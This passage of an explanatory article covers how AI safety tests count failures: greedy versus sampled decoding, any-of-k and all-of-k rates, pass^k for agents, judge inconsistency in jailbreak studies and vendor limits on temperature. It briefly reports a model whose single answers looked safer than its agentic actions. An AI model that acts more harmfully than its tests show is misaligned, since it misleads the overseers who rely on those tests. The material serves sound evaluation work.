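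| Metric | Model A | Model B | Worked set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy failure rate | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Single-sample failure rate | 5% | 2% | 6.5% |
| Any of 20 responses unsafe | 5% | 26% | 23% |
| All 20 responses unsafe | 5% | practically 0% | 0.6% |
| Majority vote of 11 unsafe | 5% | practically 0% | 5% |
| Chance that a failure recurs on the next try | 100% | 5% | 65% |

If the tester draws 20 responses to each prompt, Model A should give about 100 unsafe responses, all on the same five prompts, and Model B about 40, spread over about 26 prompts. Model A therefore has the higher single-sample rate, which counts every unsafe response, but Model B has the higher any-of-20 rate, which counts each prompt at most once. Model B overtakes Model A at the third attempt, when the share of prompts with at least one unsafe response rises from 3.9% to 5.7% for Model B and stays at 5% for Model A.

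Model B is therefore safer for people who ask once, and Model A is safer if users can retry and one harmful answer is enough. A greedy test gives the right ranking for people who ask once, but Model B would still score zero if the 40 prompts had p = 0.4 and safe greedy responses. Its single-sample rate would then be 16%, more than three times Model A's.

The models also need different repairs. Model A's developer can find all five failing prompts by running each prompt once, and can then check that a fix works. Running Model B's prompts once would produce about two failures, and running them again would probably produce different ones.

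### Six kinds of deployment

The next table gives a suitable metric for each of six deployments, and what a greedy test can and can't certify.

| Deployment | Most useful metric | A greedy test can certify | A greedy test can't certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline at temperature zero | Greedy failure rate on the production system | Behaviour on the tested prompts, apart from near-ties | Behaviour on each new prompt |
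| Sampled consumer chat at scale | Single-sample rate times the number of requests | Which tested prompts are systematic failures | The failure rate that users experience |
| Service whose users can retry | Any-of-k rate, with k set to the attempts a user can make | The result of identical retries, if the product also runs at temperature zero | The result of sampled or reworded retries |
| Released weights | Any-of-k rate for large k, at the riskiest settings and after fine-tuning | That some harmful answers are available on the first try | That a harmful answer is out of reach |
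| Long-running agents | Share of complete runs with a harmful action | The next action from one exact starting point, apart from near-ties | The outcome of a whole run |
| Systems that vote | Failure rate of the final output | Which prompts have an unsafe greedy response | Whether unsafe responses are in the majority |

Greedy testing works best for a fixed pipeline, such as one that sorts insurance claims, because the test measures what the product does. The main uncertainty is how the product will handle new inputs. If the test prompts are a random sample of real inputs, the 3/n bound applies to the share of inputs that fail.

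The operator should test the same service the product will use. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two hosted Claude models at temperature zero. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 but 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. Kadadekar's tests showed that most changes in wording don't affect safety, but a repeated test would show how often they do in a particular product. The operator should also count model calls, because failures add up when one document takes many calls or an agent takes many steps.

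In consumer chat, even a small failure rate produces many failures because there are so many users, so developers need to measure the single-sample rate accurately at the product's settings. The greedy rate is a poor substitute because, although it was close to the sampled rate for Llama 2 13B, it was too low for the fine-tuned Llama models that Fraser and colleagues tested. An average can also hide a small group of people who face most of the risk, such as those asking about suicide, so developers should report the rate for severe topics separately.

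If users can retry, the k in the any-of-k rate should come from the product's limits. A service that suspends an account after 20 refused requests could use the any-of-20 rate, provided people can't easily open new accounts. The test should include reworded requests, which can succeed even at temperature zero.

A developer that releases a model's weights can't control the temperature, the number of attempts or further training, and can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded. A safe greedy response is therefore almost no evidence that the released model is safe, although a harmful one is strong evidence of danger. For example, repeated sampling can extract many memorised passages that greedy decoding misses. Forecasting methods can estimate the results of more attempts than the developer can run, but a forecast made before release won't apply to a model that somebody later trains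 on harmful examples.

Test runs for agents need to be as long as real ones and use the same tools and permissions, because a model's answers to single questions can look safer than its actions, as Mythos 5's did. The operator can reduce the risk per run by limiting the number of steps or requiring a person to approve some actions, so the test should include those controls too.

A system that votes needs to be tested on its final output, with the judge in place. The greedy result can be wrong for such a system. For example, the earlier prompt with "Sure" at 0.40 fails under greedy decoding but usually passes a vote.

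### When every attempt has to succeed

A customer who asks an airline's agent to change a flight needs the first attempt to succeed, because retrying doesn't help if the agent has already cancelled the wrong booking. The airline also needs the agent to succeed for the next customer with the same request. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer service agents, therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks.

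Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task, its pass@8 is practically 100% and its pass^8 is 43%. Pass@8 suits a programmer who can test eight candidate programs and keep one that works, while pass^8 suits a company that handles the same kind of request eight times.

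If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the unbiased estimate of pass^k for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

which is the share of all possible choices of k attempts that contain only successes. With eight successes in ten attempts, the estimate for three attempts is 56/120, or 47%. Using the observed rate directly would give 0.8³, or 51%, and that method is too high on average.

In these tests, the user's instructions and how the database responds stay the same between attempts. Attempts vary because the messages of both the agent and a simulated user are sampled. Setting only the agent's temperature to zero would therefore not make the attempts identical, since the simulated user could still phrase things differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) considers the benchmark well suited to measuring consistency because its long dialogues also let errors accumulate.

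*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the tests to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the single-attempt success rate to get a robustness score. This ratio is the chance that an agent that has completed a task once would complete it again on two more attempts. For two agents with a single-attempt success rate of 50%, one that always completes half the tasks and never the others scores 1, while one with an even chance on every task scores 0.25. A bad agent can therefore score high if it fails the same tasks every time.

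If "success" means a safe response, pass^k is one minus the any-of-k failure rate. For Model B, all 20 responses are safe on about 74% of prompts. But in these benchmarks, success means reaching the expected final state. An agent can fail harmlessly by giving up or harmfully by refunding the wrong person. Pass^k doesn't distinguish between the two, so a company should count harmful runs separately.

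### When every attempt fails

An all-of-k rate can also count harmful verdicts. Monteuuis and colleagues proposed Consistency for Attack Success, which counts a jailbreak prompt as successful only if all k verdicts are harmful. They argue that the usual single verdict counts lucky draws as successes and exaggerates how well attacks work.

If each verdict comes from a new response and the judge is accurate, a prompt with failure probability p fails all k times with probability p^k. The any-of-k rate shows whether a persistent user could get a harmful answer, while the all-of-k rate shows how many failures a developer can reliably reproduce. As k grows, the all-of-k rate approaches the share of prompts that fail every time, which would be zero in the worked set. A small k is therefore more useful for finding frequent failures. A prompt with p = 0.9 has a 73% chance of failing three times in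 a row but only a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row.

In the paper's experiments, however, the measure mostly reflected the judge's inconsistency. Across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, raising k from 1 to 10 lowered attack success by 12 to 24 percentage points. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, the drop disappeared in every combination. If the ten verdicts had depended on ten newly sampled responses, some of the drop should have remained. The results therefore provide little evidence of how repeatably the models failed.

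The judge's temperature could greatly change the measured success rate. When an attack counted as successful only if the judge flagged the response as harmful ten times out of ten, one attack's success rate was 86% with the judge at temperature zero and 32% at temperature 1. The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. If a judge correctly flags a harmful response 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it flags the response ten times in a row only 82% of the time. Requiring ten harmful verdicts removes false alarms but misses more harmful responses, which may be the worse error in a safety test. Using the majority verdict would treat the two kinds of error more evenly, though neither rule corrects a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

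### What benchmarks do

MLCommons, an independent organisation that develops AI benchmarks, ran an early version of its safety test at a temperature of 0.01 to reduce variation, according to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024). If two tokens have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35 at temperature 1, the first becomes about 630,000 times as likely as the second at 0.01, so decoding is greedy for nearly all purposes. Xie and colleagues point out that the benchmark's developers acknowledged models might give more unsafe responses at a higher temperature. Xie and colleagues chose 0.7 for their own benchmark because they considered it the most common setup in real applications.

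The later *AILuminate* (2025) covers 12 kinds of hazard instead of seven. Version 1.0 has 12,000 official prompts, 1,000 for each kind, and several judge models jointly label the responses. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers can't train on them, and publishes a tenth of a separate practice set. It also keeps the exact judges secret, because a developer could otherwise use them as a filter and get a perfect score without a perfectly safe model. But this means outsiders can't measure the judges' errors. The temperature of 0.01 is from version 0.5 and may not apply to later results.

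The prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users who ask directly or know a few simple ways around a refusal, not experts who adapt each attempt to the last response. A good grade therefore supports a claim about ordinary misuse. A company whose users can retry freely needs a separate any-of-k test.

The simplest argument for a deterministic benchmark is that it needs only one response per prompt. Drawing 20 responses to each of 12,000 prompts means generating and labelling 240,000 responses for every model. Deterministic results are also easier to compare, since two laboratories that get different scores for the same model can compare greedy responses one by one if their software matches.

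Random variation is a particular problem for a benchmark that turns rates into grades. In version 0.5, a model's overall grade was the lowest of its grades on seven tests. Suppose a model is just above the same grade boundary on all seven and has an independent 10% chance of dropping a grade on each. Its overall grade would drop in about 52% of runs.

However, sampling variation becomes a weaker reason to test at temperature zero as a benchmark grows. If the failure probabilities are distributed as in the worked set, sampling one response per prompt gives the failure rate a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points over 1,000 prompts and 0.14 points over 12,000. Evaluators can therefore run a large benchmark at the product's normal temperature and get a nearly repeatable average from the same number of responses as a greedy test. This average would be more relevant to most chat products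 than a greedy one.

An average from one draw per prompt can't show how widely failures are spread across prompts, which matters when users can retry. A benchmark could estimate this by taking one greedy and one sampled response to each of the 12,000 prompts, then drawing 19 more samples for a random 500. That would take 33,500 responses, compared with 240,000 for 20 draws on every prompt. The estimate of the any-of-20 rate would be less precise, though, and the random 500 could easily miss a rare kind of prompt.

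### When nobody outside the company can set the temperature

Outsiders can no longer choose between greedy and sampled tests for many leading models. The table shows how the developers' interfaces handle the temperature setting.

| Models | Temperature setting |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Developers should omit it; some values return an error |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Developers have to remove it |
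| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Available only with reasoning effort set to "none" |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | The interface ignores it |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* sets out the Claude rule, which also covers the top-k and top-p cut-offs. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many companies' models, reports that any non-default temperature returns an error on the previous model, Claude Fable 5.1. When Anthropic introduced the restriction with Claude Opus 4.7, AI Beat (2026) noted that it broke a lot of existing code, including safety and capability tests with the temperature fixed at zero. According to AI Beat, Anthropic's reasoning was that prompting controls a model's output more reliably.

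OpenAI's restriction is older. In the company's forum discussion *GPT-5 models*, a user quotes an error message stating that GPT-5 mini supports only the default temperature of 1. For the GPT-6 models, OpenAI also tells developers that when reasoning is on, they must remove the options that return token probabilities. This rules out methods that measure risk without sampling, such as adding up the probabilities of refusal openings or calculating the exact probability of a memorised text. A tester can still run GPT-6 Luna at temperature zero with reasoning off, but the result may not apply to a product that uses reasoning.

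Google deprecated the temperature setting on 21 July 2026 (Google, 2026). According to its guide to its latest models, Google ignores the setting on Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite and will return an error for it in future generations. Google's business interface ignores it too, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page. Ignoring the setting is worse for testers than returning an error because, as with OpenRouter, they get no warning and may report sampled responses as greedy. Repeating a prompt doesn't reliably reveal the mistake, because responses from a hosted model can vary even at temperature zero.

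Google suggests writing explicit rules in the system instruction to make responses more deterministic. These rules may help a product, but they change the model's probabilities without stopping the decoder from sampling. A test with these rules measures how the model behaves under them, so it can't replace a greedy test of the original prompt.

If a product's temperature is fixed and no user can obtain a greedy response, the single-sample and any-of-k rates at that temperature describe its risk better than a greedy rate would. However, outsiders can't measure the surviving share, because they need greedy responses to tell which failures would remain at temperature zero. Only the developer can publish that figure.

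The chance that a failure recurs when the same prompt is sampled again can partly substitute for the surviving share. It equals the average of p² divided by the average of p, where p is a prompt's chance of failure, and a tester can estimate it from two or more sampled responses per prompt. In the worked set it is 65%, close to the surviving share of 69%, but the two can differ widely. If every failing prompt were like the earlier one with "Sure" at 0.40, the surviving share would be 100%, while a failure would recur only 40% of the time.

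### What to report

Monteuuis and colleagues want papers on attacks to report how many harmful verdicts they required and the judge's temperature. They treat the tested model's temperature as optional, because changing it moved success rates by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction, and never changed the ranking of attacks. Leaving it out may be fine for ranking attacks, but 18 points is a large difference when assessing a deployment. The temperature can also affect the any-of-k rate even when the single-sample rate stays flat, as happened on Llama 2 13B.

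The most useful addition to a safety report would be the number of unsafe responses to each prompt. Suppose three of ten responses to a prompt are unsafe. The estimated chance that a single response is unsafe is 30%, that at least one in five is unsafe is 92%, and that two in a row are unsafe is 7%. Readers can use these counts to calculate the metric that fits their product, for any number of responses up to the number sampled. A developer who keeps the prompts secret can still publish the counts.

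At a minimum, a safety report should include:

- The settings: the model version, temperature, top-k and top-p cut-offs, reasoning effort and system prompt, with the tools and step limit for agents. If the company fixes or ignores the temperature, the report should mention it.
- The number of draws per prompt, or of complete runs per task, and whether the wording changed between them.
- The aggregation rule: whether a prompt counts as failed after one unsafe response, any of k, all of k or a majority, and how the results for different topics combine into one score.
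- The judge's error rates: how often it flags safe responses and misses unsafe ones, according to people who checked responses from the same model, along with the judge's own temperature.
- The greedy verdict for each prompt, if the tester can obtain it, so that readers can calculate the surviving share.
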